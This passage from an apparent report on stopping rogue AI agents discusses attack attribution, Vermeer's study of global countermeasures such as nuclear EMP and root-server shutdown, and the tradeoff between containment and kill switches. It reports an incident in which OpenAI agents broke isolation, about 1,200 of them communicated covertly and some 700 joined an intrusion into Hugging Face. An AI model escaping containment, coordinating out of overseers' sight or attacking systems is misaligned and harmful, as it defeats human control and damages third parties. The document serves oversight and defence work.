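The company should also practise finding out whose agent is causing trouble, because it won't know to stop its own agents until it has traced the trouble to them. In a RAND exercise, participants playing the US National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, attributing the attack correctly emerged as a key need. The same problem arose when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came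 from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later.

### Stops wider than one company

The top step of the ladder stops only one company's service. If copies of a dangerous AI have spread across the world, only much wider measures could reach them all. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three such measures that the United States might conceivably carry out alone.

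One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that strong coverage of the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings that house large computers would shield them to an uncertain degree, but power lines are more exposed. Other nuclear states might mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate.

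Another option is to shut down the internet. The most feasible way may be through the 13 root servers at the top of the system that translates web names into numerical addresses. Nine of their 12 operators have headquarters in the United States. If the servers were shut down, most look-ups would fail after about a day. A capable AI could store the addresses and continue, but most people could not. Hospitals, banks and emergency services would suffer, and the people hunting the AI would have to coordinate without the internet.

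The third is to release specialised AI programs that compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down. Such programs are still speculative and could themselves get out of control.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. The first two could also easily do more harm to people than to the AI. The study excludes local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which Vermeer expects to be better whenever the target's location is known. A company therefore has good reason to stop a suspicious agent early, even if some stops prove unnecessary, because there may be no acceptable way to shut the agent down once it has copied itself elsewhere.

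### The containment objection

*Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* (Smith, 2026) rejects the kill switch in favour of containment, which means limiting in advance what an agent can reach and do. There is a good case for relying on containment, because a limit works before anybody has noticed a problem and doesn't require anyone to make a decision at 3 am. In the invoice fraud, a cap of ten payments would have prevented more of the loss than the engineer's stop did. Limits also don't create a single command that an intruder could use to switch everything off.

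But containment sometimes fails. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. According to later counts, which Perez summarises, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and about 700 joined the attack, and someone then had to stop them. Limits also can't prevent harm that an agent does within its proper job. An agent that orders drugs needs permission to do so, and a wrong dose can look much like a right one until a pharmacist notices a pattern.

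Isolating a running agent is a narrow kill switch, even if it is called containment. It needs a trigger, someone with the authority to use it and a channel for sending the command, and an attacker can misuse it to isolate a healthy agent.

Machine builders settled a similar question by requiring both, so a saw needs a guard as well as a stop button. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* explains that their standards class an emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure" because it doesn't keep people away from the hazard. Like the pipeline's two valves, containment and a switch protect best if their failures are independent. In the hospital and retailer design, their failures aren't independent because the same gate enforces the payment limits and carries out the stops. An attacker who gets past the gate defeats both, and the customers then have to cancel the agents'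 accounts themselves.
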